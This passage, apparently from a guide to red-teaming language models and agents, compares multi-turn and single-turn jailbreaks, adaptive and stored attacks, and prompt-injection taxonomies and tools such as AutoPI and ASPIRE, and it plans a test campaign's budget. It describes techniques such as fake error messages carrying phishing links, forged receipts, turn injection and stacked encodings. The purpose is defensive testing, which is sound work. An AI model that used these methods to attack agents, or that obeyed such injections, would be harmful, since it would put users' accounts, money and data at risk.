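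Crescendo, the best-known of the five strategies, had the lowest average success rate (20.04%), and role-play had the highest (29.89%). A campaign that uses only Crescendo for multi-turn attacks could easily miss a weakness that another strategy would expose.

Neither Cisco study shows how much the conversation itself contributes to the attack's success. The single prompts were fixed, while the multi-turn attacker could adapt, had several chances and had a different set of goals. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises this problem for multi-turn methods in general, since a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget.

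Comparisons that hold more of these factors constant tend to find smaller or less regular differences. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both formats and found similar average success rates, 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations. But the sets of successful attacks differed. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. On GPT-3.5, some attacks worked only as single prompts, and none worked only as conversations. These models are old, but the result is a good reason to use both formats even when their overall success rates are similar.

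*David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single-turn attacker and a multi-turn attacker with up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, their peak success rates were 73.1% and 77.4%, respectively. The single-turn attacker converged on prompts of about 70 tokens, although it could have written much longer ones. Three turns leave little room for slow escalation, so this comparison may not apply to longer conversations.

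*MultiBreak* (2026) found that success rose with the number of turns for the same harmful goals, with gains of up to 44.8% at six turns. That maximum comes from the five categories of harm where single prompts had done worst, so the largest improvement would be expected there.

A single technique can also produce a large average. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could make a payment agent transfer money without permission. At the study's middle levels of difficulty, with the model as the only defence, 10 of 36,637 single-turn attempts in the listed categories succeeded, as did 130 of 34,913 multi-turn attempts. But 112 of those 130 involved a forged receipt. Without that category, the counts were 9 and 18, each out of more than 32,000 attempts. Reporting only the totals would suggest that multi-turn attacks were broadly dangerous, when the owner mainly needed to fix how the agent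 handled receipts.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not directly compare published multi-turn success rates, because the studies differ in their goals, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that testers report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden policy signals, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether an attack counts as successful after one harmful reply or only once the target completes a harmful task.

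### Cost and repeatability

Besides the extra tokens that Xu and colleagues measured for PAIR, long conversations have a cost of their own, because the target has to process the earlier messages again at every turn. If each exchange adds $L$ tokens, the history that the target rereads over $n$ turns comes to

$$L \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

At 500 tokens per exchange, the target model processes 22,500 tokens of earlier exchanges over a 10-turn conversation and 95,000 over a 20-turn one, so doubling the length more than quadruples this total. Some providers charge less for text they have processed recently, but the attacker model and the judge may need to process the history too. The turns must also run in sequence, though a tester can run many conversations at once.

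These searches still need far fewer queries than GCG, an older method that uses the target's internal values to build a string of characters that makes the target comply. Nasr and colleagues put GCG at 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a string of 20 tokens. The shop couldn't run GCG directly on a rented model anyway, because it has no access to the model's internal values.

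Results from an adaptive attack are harder to reproduce than results from a stored prompt. The attacker model and the target both produce partly random text, and a small difference in the first reply can change the rest of the conversation. Chang and colleagues warn that repeat runs of their test may give different results.

Several runs per goal give a better estimate, but a reliable one requires many runs. If 11 of 20 runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. A fix that appears to lower the rate from 55% to 40% in 20 runs may have had no effect.

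The attacker model's provider may also update it between two campaign runs, which can make the attack stronger or weaker while the target stays the same. The report should therefore name the attacker model and its version. The tester should also save every successful prompt to add to the regression set as a signature attack. A saved conversation is less useful for this because its later messages may not make sense if the target answers the first one differently.

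### Attackers that refuse and judges that mislead

Most general-purpose models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak can look like one. If the attacker model refuses, a poorly written program might send the refusal to the target as though it were an attack. The target would give a harmless answer, and the report would show a successful defence. Testers should count these cases separately and leave them out of the success rate.

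OpenAI's researchers avoided the problem in their early experiments by using an internal "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse. Other companies usually can't get such a model from a leading developer. They can use an older or smaller model that refuses less, but it may also be worse at planning an attack. *Not All Turns Matter* used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters for PAIR, and Cisco's 2025 study used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Low success rates with attackers like these are weak evidence that a target would resist a more capable one.

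In an adaptive attack, the judge's scores influence which prompts the attacker model sends next, whereas in a signature attack they only grade the replies. Suppose the judge gives high marks to any reply that contains an address. The attacker model may learn to make the assistant invent addresses, and the program will stop and report a leak without having tried to reach customer B's record.

Even rare mistakes by the judge matter when a search stops at the first apparent success. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, a search through 50 harmless replies has about a 39% chance of ending in a false success.

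*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used PyRIT to run 20 Crescendo attacks for each of ten goals on a Llama model with "circuit breakers", a type of training against harmful output. The judge scored 54.2% of the attacks as successful, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks in earlier work. But the judge's scores did not always match the researchers' definition of a successful jailbreak, so they carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm them. The defence clearly had a weakness in multi-turn conversations, though its size is less certain.

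An attacker can exploit a judge by putting harmful text into its own prompt and asking the target to translate it. The output is harmful but tells the user nothing new, so GPT-Red's training program rejects such attacks. The shop's best protection is to confirm each success with a check that did not guide the search, such as looking for the planted street name.

### What human testers still find

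Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of defence. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every scenario, even with limited information and feedback. The search had therefore missed attacks that people could find, but comparing one program with a large crowd does not show that a single hired tester would beat the program.

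OpenAI's 2026 comparison seems to show the opposite, with 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for humans. The attacker had improved a great deal by then, but the two human figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI's short account gives the 13% as a share of scenarios, while the paper describes the comparison in terms of average attack success rates. If the figure is an average over individual human attacks, the contestants as a group could have broken many more than 13% of the scenarios.

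GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from that contest, except one that the scoring had misjudged. But this was a signature test, because the attacks were stored and the people who wrote them couldn't see GPT-5.6's replies and try again.

Wallace and colleagues say that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed, so their result does not make it better than humans in every respect. Its training supplied the goal and the place for each attack, and people chose the three objectives in the vending-machine test. A person testing the shop's agent might notice that it will change the e-mail address on an account and, in a separate conversation, send a password reset to the new address. Each action is allowed, but together they give an attacker control of the account. An attacker model with the goal of obtaining customer B's address might never try this combination.

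Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers full details of the defences, since a strong attacker may know them too. The shop could also give its testers the transcripts in which the adaptive attack nearly succeeded, and ask them to try approaches the program had not tried.

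## Why one attack type is not enough

A campaign with only one type of attack can miss a weakness because it never tries the kind of attack that works, or because it stops trying that kind too early. Signature attacks are designed to stop early, while adaptive attacks continue for longer but sometimes with the wrong approach. A search that has found a reliable trick also tends to keep using it, which is how GPT-Red's early versions ended up with only a few strategies.

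### The weakest class

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, state the case for variety as an inequality. They sort prompt injections into classes according to how the attacker builds the text, such as fictional framings or fake system messages. For a target $f$, they write $R_c(f)$ for its survival against a best-effort attacker who may use only class $c$. In a test, survival is the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeds. An attacker needs only one class that works, so the figure that matters is the lowest survival over the set $C$ of all classes. A campaign that tries only a subset $S$ measures the left-hand side of

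$$\min_{c \in S} R_c(f) \ge \min_{c \in C} R_c(f)$$

A minimum over fewer items can't be lower, so the campaign overstates robustness unless $S$ contains the weakest class.

Suppose the shop's agent resists fictional framings in 95% of scenarios, encoded requests in 92%, and planted text that imitates a message from the order system in 60%. A campaign that used only the first two classes of attack would report 92% as the lowest rate. Running it longer wouldn't reveal the weakness, because it doesn't include the third class.

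Even the 60% is an upper limit, because an attacker who can use all three classes breaks every scenario that any one of them breaks. If the fake order-system messages already break everything the other two do, the agent survives 60% of scenarios. If the three classes break entirely different scenarios, their failure rates of 5%, 8% and 40% add up and the agent survives only 47%. A tester can find out how much the classes overlap only by running all three on the same scenarios.

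The inequality also assumes a best-effort attacker, which real programs can fall well short of. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). At 150 attempts per scenario, the older Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to turn injection, survival on the same scenarios fell to 36%. Turn injection is a type of fake-source attack, in which planted text imitates the structure of the conversation.

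Taking options away from the attacker therefore raised its success rate from 40% to 64%. This couldn't happen with a perfect attacker, because the general attacker could also have used turn injection. It evidently did so too rarely or too badly. A tester can't assume that an adaptive attack has covered a class of attacks just because it was free to use them. The percentages may not apply to Google's current model, since thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company's claim that Argon significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all its prompt-injection tests.

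### Sweeping a list of techniques

AutoPI, the program that Damianakis and Psounis built, attacks AI agents through indirect prompt injection (planted text that the agent will read). It works from PIATLAS, a taxonomy by the same two researchers. PIATLAS has six classes, one for each part of the injection that an attacker can change:

- the instruction itself, so that the model takes it as a command and gives it priority (7 techniques)
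- its apparent source, for instance by dressing it up as a tool's status message (5)
- its legibility, through encoding or a switch of language (8)
- the reasons to comply, such as authority or urgency (7)
- the situation, such as a persona or a story (4)
- the form of the reply, for example with wording that discourages a refusal (3)

The 34 techniques divide further into 132 sub-techniques.

F5's sample campaign attacks a model directly, so it fits this taxonomy only roughly. Its DAN and fictional vectors both change the situation, and its three converters all change legibility, but its conditional vector is harder to place. A list with three vectors and three converters may therefore cover only two or three of the six classes. The agent benchmarks that researchers usually use to evaluate defences are also narrow, covering two to four classes according to Damianakis and Psounis. People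 who attacked a live defence used fake sources, obfuscation and social pressure far more often than these benchmarks do.

For each scenario, AutoPI can start with a fixed injection, called a seed. It can also sweep the taxonomy by having an attacker model write one short line for every sub-technique. When a line fails, a judge can diagnose why, and the attacker model then writes a different variant in the same style. In campaign terms, the seed is a signature attack, rewriting failed lines is an adaptive attack, and the sweep resembles F5's agent attack prompts.

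In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the attacker wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. The sweep succeeded on its seventh attempt, which used a fake error message in the article offering the link as a fallback.

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. It has 949 scenarios, each of which pairs an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal, and a program checks whether the agent carried out that goal. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that also served as the attacker model and the judge. Damianakis and Psounis compared two strategies. One refined AgentDojo's own seed up to 600 times. The other sent the seed, swept all 132 sub-techniques and refined each failed line up to three times, for a maximum of

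$$1 + 132 \times (1 + 3) = 529$$

attempts per scenario. AutoPI stopped work on a scenario at the first success.

| Strategy | Maximum attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken (%) | Techniques that worked (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1 | 10.4 | 5 |
| Seed, then sweep | 133 | 24.4 | 26 |
| Seed, sweep and refinement | 529 | 42.9 | 31 |
| Refinement of the seed | 529 | 67.0 | 20 |
| Refinement of the seed | 601 | 68.2 | 20 |
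| Both strategies together | 529 + 601 | 70.6 | 32 |

With 529 attempts each, refining the seed broke far more scenarios, while the sweep found many more ways to break them. The seed was a strong attack that AgentDojo's developers wrote for these scenarios, phrased as an authoritative note that the agent should act on before continuing its task. About 99% of the successful attacks refined from it kept at least one of its techniques. Refinement had produced all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100, and the next 500 attempts broke more scenarios without adding a new one. The sweep had found 24 techniques by attempt 100 and was still finding new ones later.

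A technique counts as covered after a single success anywhere in the benchmark, so the 31 techniques are not equally dangerous. Some appeared in fewer than 1% of the sweep's successes. But the count may be too low, because a technique that came late in the sweep was not tried in scenarios that an earlier one had already broken.

Attackers trained in advance also had high success rates but narrower coverage. Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% of the scenarios with the same compute as AutoPI's sweep strategy. Its successful attacks covered 21 techniques, and more than 99% of these attacks included a claim of authority. The three rival programs in the comparison together covered 28 techniques, including three that never worked for the sweep.

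Without a good seed, refinement loses its advantage. The researchers reused the AgentDojo seed on another benchmark, IPI Arena, where it broke none of the 41 scenarios. With 529 attempts per scenario, refining the seed broke 12 scenarios and the sweep strategy broke 14. The two-scenario difference is too small to show that the sweep is better, but there is no sign of the 24-point lead that refinement had on AgentDojo.

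### Is the wider coverage real?

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIATLAS, and the coverage score uses the same list. AutoPI would naturally score well on it, so Damianakis and Psounis checked whether the result was circular.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection in three separate calls. It saw only the text, without the name of the program or the intended technique, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed. Only 73% of the successful sweep lines received the sub-technique that AutoPI had asked for, so the labels did not simply copy AutoPI's plan.

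They also compared the programs at 98 successes each, since a program with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. The sweep strategy covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 14.9 for refining the seed and 20.4 for PIMiner, the best rival program, which builds a library of attack strategies in advance.

In the last check, the researchers measured how far apart each program's successful attacks were without using the taxonomy. They used embedding models, which convert each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. With one embedding model, PIMiner roughly matched the sweep strategy. With another, PIMiner came first and AutoPI's two strategies were nearly tied. But the sweep strategy led with both models on scenarios that the seed had failed to break.

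The sweep clearly reaches more of the techniques in PIATLAS. It is less certain how much more varied its attacks are in general, because the answer depends on the measure. Embedding distance can't settle the question, since trivial edits to a text can increase the distance between two copies of the same attack.

### How much the strategies overlap

At their full budgets, the two strategies broke 68.2% and 42.9% of the AgentDojo scenarios. If success with one told you nothing about success with the other, the share broken by at least one of them would be

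$$1-(1-0.682)(1-0.429) \approx 0.818$$

The measured share was 70.6%, about 11 points lower and close to the 68.2% that refining the seed achieved alone. The two strategies overlapped on 40.5% of all scenarios (68.2 + 42.9 − 70.6), so refining the seed broke about 94% of the scenarios that the sweep strategy broke.

Some of this overlap comes from the experiment's design, because both strategies start with the same seed. But if we exclude the 10.4% of scenarios that the seed broke and assume independence for the rest, the predicted union is still about 80%.

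A more likely explanation is that some scenarios are easier than others for almost any attack. Suppose two attacks each break 90% of the easy scenarios and 10% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both, so that each breaks 50% overall. If the attacks were independent across all scenarios, together they would break 75%. If they are independent only within each group, together they break 99% of the easy scenarios and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. Combining overall success rates as if attacks were independent therefore tends to overstate what a mixed campaign will achieve.

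Adding the sweep to the refined seed raised the share of scenarios broken by only 2.4 percentage points, or around 23 scenarios. Running both took 1.75 times the compute of the sweep alone and more than twice that of refining the seed alone. More attempts with the refined seed might have done as well. Its success rate had risen by 1.2 points between 529 and 601 attempts, and at half that pace it would have gained another 2.4 points in about 290 more attempts. This extrapolates from the end of one curve, but it gives reason to doubt that the gain came from the variety of attacks.

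The gain in techniques, from 20 to 32, is harder to explain away, because refining the seed had found no new techniques in its last 500 attempts. The value of a second attack depends on what the campaign already contains. A tester who had begun with the sweep would see almost the opposite result, and adding the refined seed would raise the share of scenarios broken by nearly 28 points but add only one technique.

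The smaller tests produced too few successes to conclude much. In IPI Arena, at the budgets used for the combined figure, one strategy broke 11 of the 41 scenarios, the other broke 14, and together they broke 16. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, each broke 6 of 97 and the two together broke 7, of which the seed accounted for 4. A mixed campaign against a target like that may produce only a handful of successes. The sweep strategy's successes against Haiku still belonged to five of the six classes, compared with three for the refined seed.

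### Combining strategies in one search

Damianakis and Psounis added up the results of two separate runs, whereas *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) passes findings between two strategies. ASPIRE tests agents for prompt injection without a fixed list of attacker goals. Each test combines a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place for the planted text. ASPIRE also writes an ordinary user request that will lead the agent to that place.

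ASPIRE keeps a map of the routes by which planted text might reach a harmful action, and marks each as untested, supported or blocked. An "Explore" expert proposes tests for new or uncertain routes. An "Exploit" expert works on the promising ones by repeating successes, repairing near misses and testing whether a method also works elsewhere. Each test result updates the map for the next round. A test counts as a success only if fixed rules confirm that the harmful consequence occurred and the record connects it to the planted text.

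He and colleagues tested Gemini 3.7 Flash in AgentDojo's environments. The Explore expert alone succeeded in 40.0% of tests and found 81 distinct vulnerabilities. The Exploit expert alone succeeded more often, in 45.5% of tests, but found only 24. Using both experts raised the success rate to 52.4% and the number of distinct vulnerabilities to 96.

If the experts had merely taken turns without helping each other, the success rate would probably have been between 40.0% and 45.5%. The actual rate was higher, which suggests that exploration supplied good candidates and exploitation got more successes from them. However, the comparison has weaknesses. On its own, the Exploit expert could use only candidates from the survey ASPIRE makes before testing, so its coverage was almost certain to be narrow. Each expert also proposes up to eight tests a round for eight rounds, so removing one may halve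 the number of tests. In that case, some of the increase from 81 to 96 would come from extra testing.

These success rates aren't comparable with AutoPI's, because ASPIRE counts successful tests instead of broken scenarios and can choose the user's request. But both studies suggest that passing results from one attack to another helps. AutoPI's seed broke 10.4% of scenarios when the program sent it once and 68.2% after refinement. A campaign can similarly give its adaptive attack the stored prompts that came closest to working, which would go unused if the attacks weren't connected.

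ASPIRE also shows how a success rate can mislead someone choosing a defence. PI-Guard, a filter that detects injections, reduced the success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked to find actions that don't depend on that request, reduced it only to 51.0%. Yet Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON eliminated more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

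### Objections to mixing

One could argue that testing several attack types is unnecessary, because a real attacker needs only one that works. If a claim of authority gets the shop's agent to pay a false refund, the shop already knows that the agent is unsafe, and testing 19 more techniques would not change that conclusion.

This is right about the verdict, but the shop also has to repair the agent, and how useful the other techniques are depends on the repair. Suppose the shop trains the model to distrust claims of authority. Nearly every successful attack from Climbing the Hill contained such a claim, so the shop might replay those attacks and conclude that it had solved the problem. The successful attacks from the sweep would be a harder test, because many of them work in other ways.

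Training a model against a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which ReTA's developers, who were building a defence against prompt injection, added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also cite Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

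The objection that one attack type is enough is much stronger when the repair doesn't depend on wording. Suppose a shop uses ordinary code to block any refund that has no matching return. The code blocks the refund whether the attacker uses a story, a fake error message or French, and one successful attack is enough to show that the shop needs this check.

AutoPI provides some evidence for this. For each scenario they had broken, Damianakis and Psounis replayed one successful injection against three defences that control the system around the model. On the 351 scenarios that all three supported, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections still worked, depending on the defence. The injections were not adapted to the defences, so the true rates may be higher. The defences also reduced the agent's success rate at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. Still, each defence stopped most of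 a very varied set of injections.

Attackers also differ in what they know, so they may find different ways to attack the same system. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated framework that combines several attacks. Its version of TAP uses only the target's text, while Actor Critic can also use the target's probability scores. Google also relies on human testers and outside bug reports to find new attacks on its Workspace products.

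A second objection, and a serious one, is that mixing leaves too little of a fixed budget for each attack type. The Gemini 3.8 Flash result supports this objection as much as it supports variety, because the attacker that concentrated on turn injection did better than the one that could try anything. On AgentDojo, the sweep's success rate at 529 attempts was 24 points lower than the rate from refining a strong seed.

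It is hard to know beforehand which attack to concentrate on. Suppose attack A succeeds in 2% of independent attempts and attack B in 0.5%. With 100 attempts, a campaign that uses only A has an 87% chance of at least one success, and one that divides the attempts equally has a 72% chance. If the developer has trained the model to resist A completely, the first campaign's chance falls to zero, while the divided campaign still has a 22% chance. Accepting a 15-point lower chance of success when A works, in order to guard against choosing the wrong attack, makes sense for a target nobody has tested before but makes little sense if last week's run showed that A still works.

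A signature attack is worth including in any case because it requires few target calls. The single seed took up about 0.3% of the target calls in AutoPI's sweep strategy and produced about a quarter of its broken scenarios. Putting stored prompts first adds few calls to an adaptive campaign if the library is small or well chosen, but sending thousands of old prompts before the search begins adds many.

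The third objection is that coverage depends on who wrote the list. If PIATLAS divided fictional framing into films, novels and games, a program could get credit for three techniques by using one idea. ASPIRE instead counts each combination of consequence, method and place, so one method that produces the same consequence through an e-mail, a calendar entry and a file counts as three vulnerabilities. Its 96 vulnerabilities therefore aren't comparable to AutoPI's 31 techniques.

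That makes coverage a poor absolute measure, but it is still useful for comparing two campaigns if both use the same version of the same list. The comparison should also account for the number of successes, as the circularity check did. Coverage has one practical advantage over counting distinct texts, which is that a program can't raise its score by changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening sentence.

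Testing a list of attacks doesn't reveal weaknesses to attacks missing from the list. AutoPI searches for ways to build the injected text but not for where to plant it, and it excludes images and optimiser-generated strings. It also tries one sub-technique at a time, although the typical hand-written injection combines three techniques from two classes. Trying every pair of sub-techniques would alone take 8,646 attempts per scenario. In the weakest-class inequality, $C$ includes all of these omitted attacks and any classes that nobody has thought of yet. Adding classes to a campaign brings its estimate closer to the truth or leaves it unchanged, but even a perfect score on all 34 techniques would leave the minimum over $C$ unknown.

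### The separate case for operational attacks

AutoPI and ASPIRE both mix kinds of prompt injection. They give some evidence for combining stored attacks with adaptive ones. Neither study combines prompt attacks with fuzzing, encryption checks or load tests, so their results don't show how many extra weaknesses a campaign would find by adding operational attacks.

Non-prompt attacks are worth including because they test for failures that prompt attacks can't find. A TLS check can reveal that the shop's server accepts an outdated version of TLS, which no prompt wording will reveal, but it can't reveal that the assistant promises discounts. A campaign of prompt attacks could cover every technique in PIATLAS and still miss a malformed request that crashes the service.

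The weakest-class inequality doesn't apply neatly to operational attacks. It compares survival rates across classes of attack that pursue the same goals in the same scenarios. A server that accepts old encryption in one handshake has no survival rate across refund scenarios, so it makes more sense to compare lists of findings than percentages.

Those lists should overlap very little, except for some findings from fuzzing. If prompt attacks produce six findings and a TLS check produces one, the campaign has seven distinct findings, whereas overlap reduced AutoPI's combined total. The TLS check could also find nothing, and a shop whose hosting company already scans its connections may gain little from another scan.

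The objection about diluting the budget is also weaker here, because fuzzing and TLS together account for less than 2% of the attacks in F5's ready-made campaign. Load tests and cost tests can be much more expensive, so they need their own justification, such as a new model or a change in hosting.

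## Choosing the mix and dividing the budget

A tester who uses several attack types has to choose how to combine them and how many attempts to give each one. Both choices affect what the campaign can find.

### Side by side, stacked and chained

The simplest arrangement is to run attacks side by side, as in F5's sample campaign. No attack uses another's results, so the tester can run them in any order and see which attack exposed which weakness. If the tester uses the same goals for every attack, they can also measure how much the results overlap.

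The drawback is wasted information. A stored prompt might get the shop's assistant to confirm that customer B has an open order, but the adaptive attack would start without that information.

In a stacked attack, the tester applies one change on top of another, such as placing a request in a fictional story and then encoding the story in Base64. This can reveal a weakness that neither change reveals alone. A filter might catch the story in plain text, and the model might refuse the request when it is only encoded, yet the encoded story might get past both. To find out which change mattered, the tester needs four versions of the attack: the bare request, the request with only the story, the request with only the encoding, and the request with both.

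Stacked encodings can also destroy the request. Base64 text already contains digits, so if a leetspeak converter then replaces some of its letters with digits, the target can't tell the new digits from the original ones and can't reliably recover the text. If the leetspeak is applied first, the target can decode the Base64 and then read the leetspeak, though a weaker model may still make too many mistakes to answer usefully.

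Testers can check for this problem by using the same stack of encodings to ask a harmless question, such as how long the shop's returns period is. If the assistant can't answer, a failed attack in that stack is no evidence of safety.

Using more tactics in each attack doesn't necessarily help either. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 attacks that each used one randomly chosen tactic, such as role-play, and another 10,000 that each used three. Against Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, 1,830 of the one-tactic attacks succeeded, compared with 1,771 of the three-tactic attacks. The results for Mistral 7B were even closer, at 2,521 and 2,503.

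In a chained campaign, one attack uses the results of another. For example, an adaptive attack can start from the stored prompts that came closest to working, or one attack can obtain the names of the assistant's tools for another to use. Chained campaigns can therefore find weaknesses that take several steps to exploit.

In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting prompts matter. Their program takes selected prompts from sources such as vulnerability databases and research papers, then repeatedly changes them and keeps the most promising versions. It found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities across six categories in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It found 35 in five categories with random starting prompts, and 28 in four without the collection step. Small differences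 between such counts may be due to chance, but the drop from 47 to 28 is large.

Chains also pass errors from one attack to the next. If the judge wrongly marks a reply as a near miss, the adaptive attack may spend its whole budget refining a prompt that was never close to working. If all the stored prompts fail badly, the adaptive attack has no useful starting point. It may also stay too close to its starting point, as AutoPI did when it refined a single strong seed. A tester can reduce these risks by starting some of the adaptive attempts from scratch.

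### A campaign with 50 goals

Suppose the shop wants to test a staging copy of its assistant against 50 goals, such as obtaining customer B's address or a promise of a price below the listed one. The shop has templates for 20 signature vectors and four converters (Base64, a Caesar cipher, leetspeak and translation into French). Counting the unconverted prompt, that makes five converter settings.

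| Part of the campaign | Design | Target calls or scans |
|---|---|---|
| Signature attacks | 50 goals × 20 vectors × 5 converter settings | 5,000 |
| Adaptive attacks | 50 goals × 5 conversations × 10 turns | 2,500 |
| Fuzzing | 1,000 malformed or random requests | 1,000 |
| Cost test | 100 requests for very long output | 100 |
| TLS check | 1 scan of the connection | 1 |
| Total | | 8,601 |

At 60 requests a minute, this takes almost two and a half hours.

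The tester might also want to stack the converters in pairs. Order matters, so four converters make 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Together with the five existing settings, that makes 17 settings and

$$50 \times 20 \times 17 = 17{,}000$$

signature attempts. The extra 12,000 would more than double the length of the whole campaign.

Four of the pairs are pointless. Translation makes sense only as the first step, because encoded text contains nothing to translate and a translator would probably correct the leetspeak. That rules out three pairs, and the fourth is Base64 followed by leetspeak. The other eight pairs would bring the signature part to 13,000 attempts. The tester could first try those eight on a few harmless questions and drop any pair that leaves the assistant unable to answer them.

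The balance between signature and adaptive attacks depends on whether it is measured in attempts or target calls. The campaign has 5,000 signature attempts and 250 adaptive ones, a ratio of 20 to 1. In target calls the ratio is only 2 to 1, because each adaptive attempt is a whole conversation.

The two are even closer in dollar cost. Suppose each call includes 2,000 tokens of instructions and help pages, a 200-token prompt and a 300-token reply, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The signature attempts cost about $37, and the conversations cost about $30, including the cost of rereading earlier messages. The adaptive attacks also need an attacker model, and usually a judge's score after every turn, so they may cost more overall.

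These sums are small, and paying people to review the results may cost far more. At three minutes each, a person needs ten hours to check 200 reported successes. A tester who adds thousands of similar attempts should therefore allow time to sort through similar results.

Five conversations per goal is also rather few. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be only 41%.

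### Fixed shares or a broad pass first

The worked campaign uses fixed shares, which means the tester sets each attack's number of attempts before the run and does not change it. This makes two runs easy to compare and guarantees every attack a fair trial. But an attack that has failed on the first 40 goals in all five settings will still use 50 more attempts on the last ten goals.

Fixed minimums are useful even in an adaptive campaign. Wei and colleagues required their program to find vulnerabilities across most of the six categories. Without that rule, it found 44 vulnerabilities instead of 47, but all 44 were in two categories, a gap in coverage that the total alone would not show.

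A bigger budget made less difference. Doubling the limit from 1,000 prompts to 2,000 raised the number of vulnerabilities found from 47 to 49. With no limit, the program found 52, and the reported efficiency suggests it used about 4,700 prompts. The program may have run out of vulnerabilities its methods could find on that model, so the extra prompts might have been more useful for a different attack.

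Another way to divide the budget is to make a cheap, broad pass and then concentrate on whatever looks promising. The shop could send every vector in plain form to all 50 goals, for 1,000 attempts. It could then apply the four converters to the four best vectors:

$$4 \times 4 \times 50 = 800$$

The other 16 vectors should still get a small share, because a filter may block a vector in plain form but miss its encoded version. Trying each with all four converters on five goals adds 320 attempts. The signature part would then need 2,120 attempts instead of 5,000.

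The savings can go to the adaptive attack. At the prices above, the money saved would pay for about 179 more conversations of ten turns, and fewer once the attacker model and the judge are counted, although the 2,880 unused calls would be enough for 288. The shop could run two conversations for every goal and give the rest to goals where a reply came close to a failure.

A broad pass can easily miss a weak but real effect. A vector with a 2% chance of success on each goal would fail on all 50 goals about 36% of the time. There is also little direct evidence on whether a broad pass followed by adaptive work is better than dividing the same budget into fixed shares. Wei and colleagues' results support starting from good prompts, but the researchers did not test this division of the budget.

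### Letting a program choose the next attack

A program can also adjust the shares after every attempt. Statisticians call the choice of how to adjust them a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with many machines has to divide plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay more.

Zymet and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, published a method of this kind in April 2026 under the name Adaptive Instruction Composition. It uses data from an earlier project, WildTeaming, with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. One request and one tactic can form about 672 million pairs. WildTeaming picks pairs at random, whereas the new method learns which ones to pick:

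1. The program draws 500 candidate pairs at random.
2. An embedding model converts the texts into numbers.
3. A small neural network estimates how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. The program gives each pair a random score based on the estimate and its uncertainty, then selects the pair with the highest score.
5. An attacker model turns the selected pair into a prompt, and the target answers.
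6. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded, and the program updates the network.

In step 4, the score for pair $k$ comes from a normal distribution with the network's estimate $\mu_k$ as its mean and the uncertainty $\sigma_k^2$ as its variance:

$$\hat r_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

A pair with a mediocre estimate can therefore be chosen if the network's estimate is very uncertain, which keeps the program exploring. After a success, the program stops using that exact pair, so it can't raise its success rate by repeating one attack, but it can apply what it learned to similar texts.

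The researchers compared random selection with two versions of the network. The "subtle" version explores more, and the "aggressive" version concentrates on what has worked. Each method got 10,000 attempts against each target. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt, with the number of distinct harmful requests among the successes in brackets.

| Target | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
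|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had almost three times as many successes as the subtle one but covered fewer requests. It succeeded an average of more than four times on each request it broke. Its successful prompts were also more alike, while those of the subtle version were about as varied as those from random selection. AutoPI showed a similar trade-off between success and coverage.

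Which version is better depends on the purpose. A team that wants to know how many of its attack goals an attacker can reach should explore more. A developer who needs many examples of a known weakness to train a filter may prefer the aggressive version.

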